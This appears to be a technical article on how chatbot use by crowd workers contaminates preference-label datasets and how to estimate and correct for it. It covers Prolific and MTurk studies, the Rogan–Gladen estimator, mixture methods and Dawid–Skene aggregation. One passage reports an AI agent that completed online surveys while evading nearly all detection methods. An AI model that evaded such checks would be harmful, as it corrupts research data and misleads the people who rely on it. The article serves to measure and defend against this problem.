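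Sehgal and colleagues separately surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and the answers suggest that self-reports miss many occasional users. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study. Others reported only how many statements on a list were true, which hides each person's answer about AI but allows an estimate for the whole group. That estimate was 14.2%. If the surveyed workers had resembled those who donated their histories, more than 40% should have said yes. Some may have forgotten a single use years earlier or not thought of it as help.

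### What deterrents achieve

In a second experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the summarising task, which combined different requests not to use AI with different obstacles to copying. Estimated AI use was 27.6% with no deterrent and 15.9% among workers who saw the abstract as an image and were directly asked not to use AI. Asking people to summarise "in your own words" made no significant difference.

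The deterrents had drawbacks. Workers asked directly not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords, which was the researchers' measure of quality. Blocking copy and paste also removes one of the best signs of AI use, so a developer who blocks it may have less contamination but more trouble estimating how much remains.

Xu and Malkin's results are less clear. On Prolific, they flagged none of the 50 participants they had asked to avoid AI and four of the 50 in the ordinary version, a difference that could be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, estimated AI use was at least 27.5%, compared with 83.7% in the ordinary version, but the two figures are not directly comparable because their main detection method relied on pasting. Blocking also did not make the data much more useful, since 29.4% of participants in that version gave worthless answers, such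 as "yes" to an open-ended question, and 13.7% left no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the survey's code.

Prolific reports in *Introducing authenticity checks* that adding a clear reminder to the question cut AI use by 61% in its internal tests. Precautions don't seem to prevent all AI use, however. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from online workers had noticed AI use in their data, and 31 of those 44 had taken precautions beforehand. The survey did not ask its own respondents to avoid AI, and nine of the 155 said they had used it to fill in parts of the survey.

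These experiments all involved written answers. Preference labellers only click on the response they prefer, so blocking paste would not stop them from submitting a chatbot's choice. Showing the two responses as images is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2023, because current chatbots can read screenshots.

### The dispute over the size of the problem

In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent he built that completed online surveys coherently and evaded nearly all detection methods. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), 10 to 52 fake responses would have flipped the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election. These findings show what such an agent could do, but not how many agents are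 taking surveys.

Two later letters were attempts to supply the missing field evidence. In the first, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots might already have entered one of their Prolific datasets, because the response times looked unusual. Chetverikov objected in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that unusual response times do not imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that their markers were insufficient, but still consider such studies vulnerable.

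Westwood and Samuel Frederick then argued in their own letter that contamination is "real and substantial". They had audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI use. Sehgal and colleagues cite the letter's projection that a 4.4% rate of AI assistance would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued that this work does not distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when given a link, and agents that maintain a believable account on a platform for months. The last is by far the hardest, and nobody in the dispute had demonstrated it. They also argued that the 2026 audit probably overstated AI use, because there was no sign that Westwood and Frederick had first applied routine quality checks. They added that nobody could verify the audit without the survey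 questions, the sampling plan and the analysis. The journal that had published Westwood's work rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

The Prolific employee, Andrew Gordon, also led a study that looked for AI agents directly. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), his team flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Prolific's detection tool had earlier flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. The flagged MTurk responses probably did not come from modern chatbots, because they showed poor comprehension and chatbots did better than people on the same survey. Gordon suspects they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result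 and had not released the tool to outside researchers. Each side accuses the other of withholding what is needed to check its claims.

Independent evidence mostly supports the critics about autonomous agents on Prolific, where Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found few signs of them. The evidence is less reassuring about MTurk and about people who consult chatbots. Gordon and Rothschild also co-wrote the early Prolific experiment that put AI use at about a third. Whether 4.4% is "substantial" also depends on the result it affects. In the running example, where machine and human preferences differ by 25 points, a 4.4% share would shift a win rate by 1.1 points, which matters only if the two systems are close.

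### Why the figures differ

The studies disagree mostly because they count different things, rather than because some are inaccurate. All the figures below come from Prolific.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Submissions in which ChatGPT supplied part of a response | Sehgal and colleagues |
| 6% | Respondents who failed a test for AI agents | Zhang, Walatka and colleagues |
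| 8% | Survey participants with suspicious pasting | *A Penny for Your Prompts* |
| 9% | Participants who probably did not compose their own text | Asher and colleagues |
| 11% | Workers who say they have ever used AI on a study | Sehgal and colleagues |
| About 33% | Workers who say they have ever used AI on open-ended questions | Zulkey |
| 35% | Summaries of scientific abstracts | Veselovsky and colleagues |
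| 45% | Pilot participants who copied or pasted anything | Rilla and colleagues |
| 68% | Weekly ChatGPT users who ever had its help on a study | Sehgal and colleagues |

The contamination share π is a share of labels, which none of these figures measures exactly. Even the 1% figure is a share of whole submissions, each of which may contain many answers. Only one exchange with ChatGPT took place in 40% of the assisted submissions, so the share of answers that came from AI was probably even lower.

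How common machine-made responses are also depends on the task. Summarising a technical abstract is the sort of work that people most want to hand over, and Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, likewise puts reported AI use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work. Sehgal and colleagues found no upward trend in machine-made responses over more than three years, although AI models improved greatly in that time.

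Detector errors make some of these figures too high and others too low, and only the 35% figure is corrected for them. If the tests for AI agents wrongly flag 2.4% of ordinary people, for example, a good part of Prolific's 6% could be false alarms. The same tests may also miss people who only consult a chatbot. Careless people can be mistaken for bots too, since some of what they do looks automated. Two researchers quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* consider careless people a bigger problem than bots.

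As with the disease test, a flag is less likely to be correct when true cases are rare. Prolific states that AI wrote 98.7% of the written answers its detector flags, and that the detector wrongly flags 0.6% of human answers. Both figures can be correct only if AI wrote at least about 31% of all the answers. If AI wrote 1% of them, a detector with the same rate of wrong flags would be right about 63% of the time when it flagged an answer, even if it caught every AI-written one.

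### Borrowing a figure for preference data

Most of these studies detect AI in written text, and it is unclear whether people use AI more or less when they only have to click. Some do use it for such answers. Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6% of AI-assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer, and that 55.1% involved something subjective, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended answers, so it would miss people who use AI only for the questions they answer by clicking.

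Xu and Malkin's surveys suggest that estimating AI use from written answers can overstate how many multiple-choice answers came from AI. Only 67.4% of the people they suspected of using AI passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, although all three chatbots they tried answered it correctly. The most likely explanation is that many suspects used AI for the written answers, then clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without much care. Some of those human clicks would be close to random.

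Contracted raters also work under different conditions from Prolific workers. AI help was more common on longer and better-paid Prolific studies, and comparing two long technical responses is more like those studies than like a short questionnaire. But a contractor on an OpenAI project can lose the job for using AI, whereas Prolific workers almost always got paid. These studies don't show which influence is stronger.

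The assumed rate of machine-made responses can reverse the result. In the running example, the 1% rate from chat histories gives a corrected human preference rate of 59.8%, and the 9% rate from keystrokes gives 58.0%. The 35% rate from the summarising task gives 49.2%, which would mean that people slightly prefer B. Published rates are therefore more useful as a range of values to try than as a single correction. A developer who needs a rate for a particular dataset has to run a detector on it and allow for the detector's errors.

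## Estimating the share of machine-made labels with an imperfect detector

As with the disease test, the share of labels that a detector flags can be well above or below the contamination share π. A developer can correct for this by measuring how often the detector makes each kind of mistake, as epidemiologists have done for disease surveys since the 1970s. Researchers now apply the same correction to AI-written text, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the verdicts of declared AI judges. None of the studies described below tried it on hidden machine-made preference labels, so using it for them is an extrapolation from other fields.

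### Measuring a detector's errors

The developer first decides whether the detector will flag single labels, work sessions or workers. Labels are the natural unit because π is a share of labels, but some evidence, such as how often a worker leaves the page, may exist only for a whole session. Flagging workers gives the share of workers who use AI, which can be far higher than π if most of them use it only occasionally.

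The flag rate and the error rates must refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an AI judge that checks the work of AI agents, used different units. The judge's sensitivity of about 0.2 was the share of failure patterns it caught, while its flag rate was the share of conversation turns it flagged. The corrected figures were therefore accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

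To measure sensitivity, the developer has people label ordinary comparisons in the usual interface by asking an AI model about each one and submitting its answer. To measure specificity, the developer has other people judge comparisons under supervision and without AI. Suppose the developer in the running example collects 200 labels of each kind, and the detector flags 120 of the machine-made labels and 10 of the human ones. Its sensitivity is then 0.60 and its specificity 0.95, so Youden's J is 0.55. J is also the difference between the flag rates for machine-made labels (60%) and human labels (5%).

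For clicks, the detector has to rely on behaviour, such as window switching. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin flagged participants who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. They compared these flags with the 46 of 199 participants they already suspected of using AI because of pasting or self-reports. The accuracy was 79.9%, only slightly higher than the 77% they would have got by flagging nobody. Their figures imply that the rule caught 24 of the 46 suspects and wrongly flagged 18 of the other 153 participants. That gives a sensitivity of 0.52, a specificity of 0.88 and a J of 0.40, all measured against suspected rather than known AI use.

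Plausible signs of AI use can also be misleading. OpenAI's reviewers look for very fast work, but the suspected AI users in this study took longer than the others (a median of 607 seconds versus 372), although the difference could be due to chance.

Summary scores are a poor basis for choosing a detector. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) compared six ways of checking whether products recommended by AI models exist in a shop's catalogue. A rule that called every product real had an F1 score of 0.78, better than one of the four serious methods and about the same as another, yet on one catalogue it overstated the share of real products by 53 percentage points. To estimate a share, the developer needs the two error rates separately.

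### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

In the running example, 2,000 of the 10,000 labels are machine-made. The detector sorts them as follows:

| Origin of the labels | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| People | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| All recorded labels | 1,600 | 8,400 | 10,000 |

The developer sees only the bottom row. Writing f for the flag rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the flags come from two sources:

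$$f = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp) = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16$$

Collecting the terms in π gives f = πJ + (1 − Sp). Solving for π gives the estimator:

$$\pi = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{J} = \frac{0.16 + 0.95 - 1}{0.55} = 0.20$$

The detector would flag 5% of labels even in a dataset with no contamination, so only the other 11 points of the 16% flag rate are evidence of machine-made labels. Each percentage point of contamination adds 0.55 points to the flag rate, so the estimated share of machine-made labels is 11 / 0.55 = 20%.

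Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the abstract, they call the raw frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. They counted a procedure as a test only if it flags true cases more often than others, meaning J is above zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that the formula also works when J is negative. So a rule that flags fast workers could still be useful if AI users turn out to be slower, provided the developer has measured its error rates. The formula fails only when J is zero, because the flag rate is then the same whatever the share of machine-made labels.

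Edwards and colleagues also describe applying the estimator separately within groups, which a developer can use to learn how the machine-made labels are split between A and B. The detector would flag 1,180 of the 6,000 labels that favour A (19.7%) and 420 of the 4,000 that favour B (10.5%). The formula converts these rates to contamination shares of 26.7% and 10%, or 1,600 and 400 machine-made labels. The machine preference rate m is therefore 0.80, estimated from the workers' own labels rather than from popular models' judgments of the same comparisons. This works only if the detector's error rates are the same for both groups.

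### How precise the estimate is

The estimate has three inputs, each with its own sampling error. The *delta method* approximates their combined effect by asking how far the result moves when each input changes slightly. In the running example, a one-point error in the flag rate moves π by 1/J, or 1.8 points. A one-point error in specificity moves it by (1 − π)/J, or 1.5 points, and a one-point error in sensitivity by only π/J, or 0.4 points. Squaring these effects, multiplying each by the variance of its input and adding them up gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published:

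$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{\pi^2\,Se(1-Se)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{n_0}\right]$$

Here n is the number of labels in the dataset, n₁ is the number of planted labels, and n₀ is the number of supervised human labels. With n = 10,000 and n₁ = n₀ = 200, the standard error is 0.027, and the 95% interval for π is about 0.15 to 0.25. If the developer knew m and q exactly, the corrected human preference rate would lie between 53% and 57%.

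About 71% of the variance comes from the supervised human labels and only 6% from the main dataset. Collecting ten times as many ordinary labels would lower the standard error from 0.027 to 0.026, while 600 more supervised labels would lower it to 0.018.

Because the variance is proportional to 1/J², halving J doubles the standard error even if nothing else changes. The table compares four detectors, with the same numbers of labels and π at 0.20:

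| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Standard error of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.027 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.016 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.016 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.120 |

Raising specificity by four points helps as much as raising sensitivity by thirty, because humans made most of the labels. The weakest detector is nearly useless for this estimate, since its 95% interval for the machine-made share would stretch from below zero to above 40%.

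A small validation sample can make the corrected estimate very imprecise, as an example from Edwards and colleagues shows. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test's error rates came from another study, in which it was positive for 208 of 221 people with HIV and negative for 31 of 32 people without it. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people.

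The formula also assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. A worker whose habits trigger the detector once will probably trigger it again, so 200 supervised labels from four people give a much less precise estimate of specificity than one label each from 200 people. If the detector flags workers rather than individual labels, n in the running example is 50 instead of 10,000, and the standard error rises to about 0.10 even with 200 validation workers of each kind.

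Resampling can account for the grouping of labels by worker. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to count similar comments in reviews of 82 scientific papers. It redrew the 82 papers at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. Each round also drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, because these had been estimated from only 70 and 94 pairs of comments, and then applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The spread of the results gave the interval for the estimate. A developer could do the same by resampling workers instead of papers.

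### Why deleting flagged labels is not enough

The simplest use of a detector is to delete whatever it flags. In the running example this removes 1,200 machine-made labels, along with 400 human ones. Of the 8,400 labels that remain, 800 are machine-made:

$$\frac{\pi(1-Se)}{1-f} = \frac{0.08}{0.84} \approx 0.095$$

If the flags are unrelated to the choices that people and AI models make, the remaining labels favour A 57.4% of the time. Deleting the flagged labels has thus removed only about half of the five-point bias, even though none of the remaining labels were flagged. Reducing contamination to 1% at the same specificity would require a sensitivity of about 96%.

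Lowering a detector's threshold catches more machine-made labels but also wrongly flags more human ones. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives when the detector GPTZero labels an essay as AI-written. When the researchers also counted essays labelled as mixed and accepted less confident classifications, the false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

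Deleting flagged labels can introduce bias if the detector is more likely to flag one choice than the other. For example, a detector that scores how closely workers agree with AI models will tend to flag people who prefer A. If 320 of the 400 wrongly flagged human labels favoured A, only 53.7% of the remaining human labels would favour A, instead of 55%.

A developer can still delete flagged labels and then correct for the machine-made labels that remain. Putting the remaining contamination of 9.5% into the mixture equation brings 57.4% back to 55%, again provided that flags are unrelated to choices. This result depends less on m than a correction of the full dataset does. If the developer's figure for m were ten points too high, the corrected rate would be 2.5 points too low without deletion and about one point too low with it.

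### Written explanations as a mixture of two kinds of text

If labellers explain their choices in writing, the developer can estimate how much of the text is AI-written without classifying any single explanation. Liang and colleagues introduced the method in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) to study peer reviews at AI conferences. They treated the whole collection as a mixture of two distributions, P for text by people and Q for text by AI models, and looked for the AI share α that made the observed texts most probable:

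$$\text{probability of the collection} = \prod_{\text{all texts } x}\left[\alpha\,Q(x) + (1-\alpha)\,P(x)\right]$$

Each x is one text, and the probabilities of all the texts are multiplied. They estimated P from reviews known to be written entirely by humans, and Q from paper reviews they had a language model write. They then checked the method on held-out texts whose origin they knew.

To see why the method works, suppose that "notably" appears in 2% of human sentences, 10% of AI-written ones, and 3.6% of the sentences in a new collection. The most probable AI share is (3.6 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 20%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator with the word as the detector, at a sensitivity of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.98. Because J is only 0.08, a single word gives a noisy estimate, so the method combines evidence from many words.

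Later studies have applied the method widely, for example to research papers in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) and to conference reviews in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026). The first of these reports that earlier tests had put the method's error below 3.5%. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) found much worse performance in one setting. It tested the method on titles and abstracts of computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022, before AI models wrote many papers. The estimated AI share was 1.9% for ordinary papers but 13.1% for reviews and surveys of earlier research, perhaps because such papers naturally use more of the words that the method associates with AI.

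Elazar and Antoniak treated these figures as false-positive rates and used the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the later estimates, assuming that the method missed no AI text. For review papers from 2025, the corrected estimate was 28.2%, while the commercial detector Pangram, which had produced no false positives on the older papers, flagged 43.3%. Both methods found more AI text in review papers than in others, but they still differed widely on the amount after the correction.

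For feedback data, the human reference texts could be explanations that people wrote under supervision, and the AI reference texts could be popular models' explanations of choices on the same comparisons. This would estimate the share of explanations written by AI, which may differ from π because a labeller may pick a response unaided and have a chatbot write the reasons.

### Estimates below zero

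The estimate is highly sensitive to specificity. With the flag rate fixed at 16% and sensitivity at 0.60, different values give the following results:

| Specificity | Estimated π | Corrected preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 55.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 57.3% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 0.80 | −0.10 | impossible |

If the detector had wrongly flagged 20 of the 200 supervised labels instead of 10, the estimated contamination would have been 12% instead of 20%. At a specificity of 0.84, false positives alone would explain every flag. At a lower specificity, we would expect false positives alone to exceed the 16% of labels that the detector flagged, and the formula would give a negative share.

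Negative estimates occur in practice. Ravikumar corrected the rates at which four AI models recommended films missing from a catalogue, and three of the corrected rates were negative because the specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples. Analysts commonly replace a negative estimate with zero. This brings the estimate into the possible range but doesn't fix the bad input, and a developer could mistake the zero for evidence that the dataset has no machine-made labels.

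Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) tested several approaches on about a million simulated datasets in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. The Rogan–Gladen estimate fell below zero or above one in 4% of the datasets. The traditional 95% intervals, including Rogan and Gladen's own, contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Lang and Reiczigel's 2014 interval performed properly. It in effect adds one flagged and one unflagged case to each validation sample, so that a perfect score in a small sample doesn't count as proof of a perfect detector.

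A Bayesian model performed about as well. It assigns π, sensitivity and specificity probability distributions between zero and one, and updates all three from the data. Flor and colleagues prefer this model but accept the Rogan–Gladen estimate with the Lang–Reiczigel interval as an alternative. Neither method can correct for error rates that do not apply to the data, a problem Greiner and Gardner pointed out in a 2000 review of veterinary tests. When the flag rate conflicts with the validation results, Flor and colleagues suggest that it may be better to make no correction until the reason is known.

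The AI judge in *Catching One in Five* raised no flags on one dataset, which left nothing to correct. When a detector's sensitivity is as low as that judge's, a flag rate near zero is compatible with many different shares of machine-made labels, especially in a small dataset.

### Validation labels that differ from ordinary work

The correction assumes transportability, meaning that the detector makes mistakes on ordinary labels at the same rates as on the planted and supervised ones. Xu and Malkin's pilot study gives two reasons to doubt this. They randomly assigned 88 student volunteers to complete a survey in person with or without an AI model, hoping to use the results to train detectors. Some of those using AI pasted in answers several paragraphs long, which were easy to spot, so sensitivity would look too high. Online workers often browse other websites while they work, but the volunteers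 did not, so nobody triggered a window-switching detector for innocent reasons and its specificity would also look too high.

Errors in the sensitivity and specificity estimates may not cancel. If the detector caught 80% of planted labels but only 60% of the machine-made labels already in the data, the developer in the running example would estimate π at 0.11 / 0.75, or about 15%, instead of 20%. Overestimating specificity would raise the estimate.

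Some labellers consult an AI but then decide for themselves, and a specificity test that uses labels made under supervision without AI misses these cases. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that labellers consult an AI on 40% of comparisons and its answer determines half of those labels. A detector that reacts to every consultation alike would flag 27% of all labels, and the formula would give 0.40 instead of the true π of 0.20. To avoid this, the developer would have to include labels that people decided for themselves after consulting an AI among the human validation cases, in realistic proportion, or estimate separately how often the AI's answer determines the label.

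Allowing workers to use AI, rather than telling them to, may produce more realistic machine-made cases. Buschmann (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, registered an experiment in which about 450 people write the end of a short story. The experiment randomly assigns them instructions that allow AI, forbid it or do not mention it, and compares a text detector's flags with their own reports of AI use. A developer who adopted this design would still need a better record of AI use than self-reports, such as a log of every request to a chatbot built into the task.

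Older data can supply known human cases more cheaply. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used webpages from before 2022 to measure false positives in a study of 5.1 million pages. They had set their main detector to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages. To check that these were mistakes, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged.

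Data from before ChatGPT cannot be used to estimate a detector's sensitivity, the share of machine-made texts it catches. The researchers who studied admissions essays could check false positives on applications from that period, but they had no known cases of AI use for estimating sensitivity. Visokay and colleagues took their sensitivity estimates from benchmarks, and found that their main detector had been trained on part of one benchmark. Leaving out the affected texts lowered its sensitivity on fully AI-written English from 0.90 to 0.73. Keeping them would have made the estimated share of AI text about 20% too low.

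### Differences between groups and over time

A detector can also make more mistakes on some people's work than on others'. The main detector of Visokay and colleagues wrongly flagged 28.5% of old bilingual pages, over six times the rate for English-only pages. It caught only 36% of AI-written non-English texts. For non-native English writers, *Style as a Confound* (2026) describes a direct test that compares a detector's results on academic texts from before ChatGPT and on professionally edited versions of the same texts. Both versions are human-written, so any systematic change in the flag rate is due to style.

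Behavioural detectors may have the same weakness. Xu and Malkin note that people sometimes copy text to look up unfamiliar words, and non-native readers presumably do this more often. Suppose the detector in the running example has a specificity of 0.85 for such readers, and a fifth of their labels are machine-made, as in the rest of the dataset. It would flag 24% of their labels. A developer who applied the general specificity of 0.95 would conclude that 35% were machine-made and might dismiss honest workers.

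An average specificity can still give the right overall π if the supervised workers have the same mix of backgrounds as the people who produced the ordinary human labels. To compare groups, the developer needs error rates for each group. Visokay and colleagues let specificity vary with language, text length, type of website and how central the site was in the web's network of links, then weighted the results by the number of pages of each kind. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compares general with group-specific reference data for the mixture method, by country and field, to show how much the choice matters. It includes a test on papers from 2021, where the true share should be close to zero.

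Error rates also change as AI models and people's habits change. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applies the mixture method with word frequencies from computer-science abstracts published before November 2023 and from AI paraphrases of them, but newer models may favour different words. If the sensitivity of the detector in the running example fell from 0.60 to 0.45, its flag rate would drop from 16% to 13%. A developer still using the old sensitivity would then estimate π at 14.5%, which would look like a fall in contamination of about a quarter even though the true share had not changed.

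Human writing is changing too. *A Penny for Your Prompts* cites work by Yakura and colleagues, who found that people have become more likely to use words typical of AI models, such as "delve". Testing a detector on text from before 2022 may therefore overstate its specificity on what people write now. A developer who collects labels continuously would have to repeat both the supervised test and the planted test, and update the planted labels whenever workers have probably switched to a new model.

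## Estimating contamination from agreement between labellers

A developer who buys an old preference dataset may receive only worker IDs and choices. There are then no keystroke logs or written explanations for a detector to examine, and it is too late to plant machine-made labels among the workers' labels. The main evidence left is how often workers agree with each other. Epidemiologists can estimate error rates from agreement alone with *latent class analysis*, which treats the true state of each case as an unobserved, or latent, category. Nobody appears to have tried this kind of analysis on preference data with a known number of hidden AI users. The closest test, described below, combined real preference data with simulated AI users.

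### Two tests in two populations

A single detector's flag rate isn't enough to determine the contamination share, because it also depends on the detector's sensitivity and specificity. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that researchers can estimate all three unknowns by using two imperfect tests in two populations. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains why by counting. The six unknowns are the disease rate in each population and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The two tests have four possible combinations of results in each population, but the proportions add up to 100%, so only three are free to vary. Two populations therefore give six free proportions, one for each unknown.

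Suppose that a developer has two detectors of unknown quality and runs both on two batches of 1,000 labels:

| | Both flag | Only detector 1 flags | Only detector 2 flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 39 | 66 | 191 | 704 |
| Batch 2 | 126 | 144 | 194 | 536 |

For each batch, the share of labels that both detectors flag is:

$$\pi\,Se_1 Se_2 + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)$$

The other three columns have similar formulas. All eight counts fit if 10% of the first batch and 40% of the second are machine-made, detector 1 has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and detector 2 has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.80. In batch 1, for example, the share flagged by both detectors is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.039.

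The counts fit equally well if "human" and "machine-made" swap places. The analyst rules out the swap by assuming that each detector flags machine-made labels more often than human ones. A detector can meet this condition and still be poor. One AI judge in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* accepted 79% of wrong answers, but it accepted right ones slightly more often.

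The veterinary study *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists three requirements for the method: the disease rate must differ between the populations, the tests must work equally well in both, and the tests must be *conditionally independent*. Tests are conditionally independent if, once a case's true state is known, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other.

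The first two requirements can conflict in feedback data. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when the populations have similar disease rates, because the second population adds little information. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024), which applies the method to machine-learning classifiers, proposes splitting a single dataset into two groups by statistical clustering. A developer might instead split comparisons into easy and hard ones, because workers may use AI more on the hard ones. But workers may also leave the page more often to look things up on hard comparisons, which would change the specificity of a detector based on window switching.

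Conditional independence is the hardest requirement to check. Suppose 100 more of the labels in batch 1 came from workers who consulted a chatbot on their phones, which neither detector can pick up. The detectors would flag these labels at the same rates as human ones, so every count in the table would stay the same. The estimate would still be 10%, although the true share would be 20%. An analyst can add a term for the dependence between two tests, but each such term is another unknown, and two tests in two populations provide only enough information to estimate the existing unknowns.

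### Workers as tests

An analyst without detectors can treat the workers as the tests. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model for this in 1979. It assumes that every item has a true label and that every worker has a fixed probability of giving each answer for each true label. With two options, these probabilities are the worker's sensitivity and specificity. For preferences, the "true" label can only mean the response that most people would choose.

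The analyst knows neither the true labels nor the workers' error rates, so the algorithm estimates them in turn. It usually starts with the majority vote on each item, then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current labels as the truth and calculate how often each worker gives each answer.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item, giving more weight to workers who seem more accurate.

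It stops when the estimates settle. The weights can differ greatly. If errors are equally likely in both directions, one worker who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

The Dawid–Skene model has no category for machine-made labels. A worker who uses AI shows up only as someone with an unusual error rate. Like the Hui–Walter method, the model also assumes that errors are independent once the truth is given. For workers 1 to K, whose answers are L₁ to L_K, and a true label Y:

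$$P(L_1,\dots,L_K \mid Y) = P(L_1 \mid Y)\times\dots\times P(L_K \mid Y)$$

### Several workers copying one model

Workers who consult the same AI model break this assumption because they share its mistakes. Suppose that five workers judge the same large set of comparisons. Three judge for themselves and independently pick the response that most people prefer 85% of the time. The other two submit the answers of one AI model, which match most people's preference 70% of the time. The algorithm's estimates develop as follows:

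| | After the majority vote | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy of the three honest workers | 83% | 64% |
| Estimated accuracy of the two AI users | 81% | 100% |
| Inferred labels that match most people's preference | 88% | 70% |

The two AI users agree on every comparison. Independent workers would almost never do that unless they were always right, so the algorithm's estimates of these two workers' accuracy gradually rise to 100%. It ends up treating the machine's answers as the truth, although most of the workers were honest, and its labels are less accurate than those from a simple majority vote. If the two had used models with unrelated errors, the algorithm would have estimated their accuracy at about 70% and given them less weight than the others.

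Checking the model's fit can make matters worse. The final estimates imply that any two honest workers should agree on 54% of comparisons, but they agree on about 75%, so an analyst looking for suspicious pairs would suspect the honest workers. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones found the same pattern in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024), using 504,000 simulated datasets with four medical tests, two of which were related. A common check identified the related pair only 12% of the time and wrongly suggested that the other two tests were related 65% of the time. Assuming independence also tended to overestimate the related tests' sensitivity and underestimate the disease's prevalence.

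A method that assumes labellers are independent can give wrong answers even when it uses each labeller's exact error rates. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which usually agree. For one combination of votes, the correct probability of a positive label is 4%, but such a method puts it at 97%.

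### Modelling the dependence

One remedy is to model the dependence between judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, which adds a term for each pair of judges' tendency to vote alike. With six AI judges, its most flexible version was right 90% of the time on whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. The figures were 79% and 72% on toxic comments, and 68% and 61% on whether summaries were correct. Kohli found much less benefit from methods that do not model dependence. A majority vote of his nine judges was 72% accurate, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Across his datasets, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps.

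Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, developed a similar remedy for human workers who share answers or run several accounts. Their model gives each pair of workers a probability H of colluding on any task. When two workers collude, they submit the same label. Otherwise each follows their own Dawid–Skene error rates. If they would agree by themselves with probability c, then:

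$$P(\text{same label}) = H + (1-H)c$$

For example, two independent workers who are each right 80% of the time on a two-option task should agree on 68% of items, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If they actually agree on 84%, then H is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or one half. The method estimates H for every pair of workers together with the workers' error rates. A penalty pushes weakly supported values of H to zero so that the method does not report collusion everywhere.

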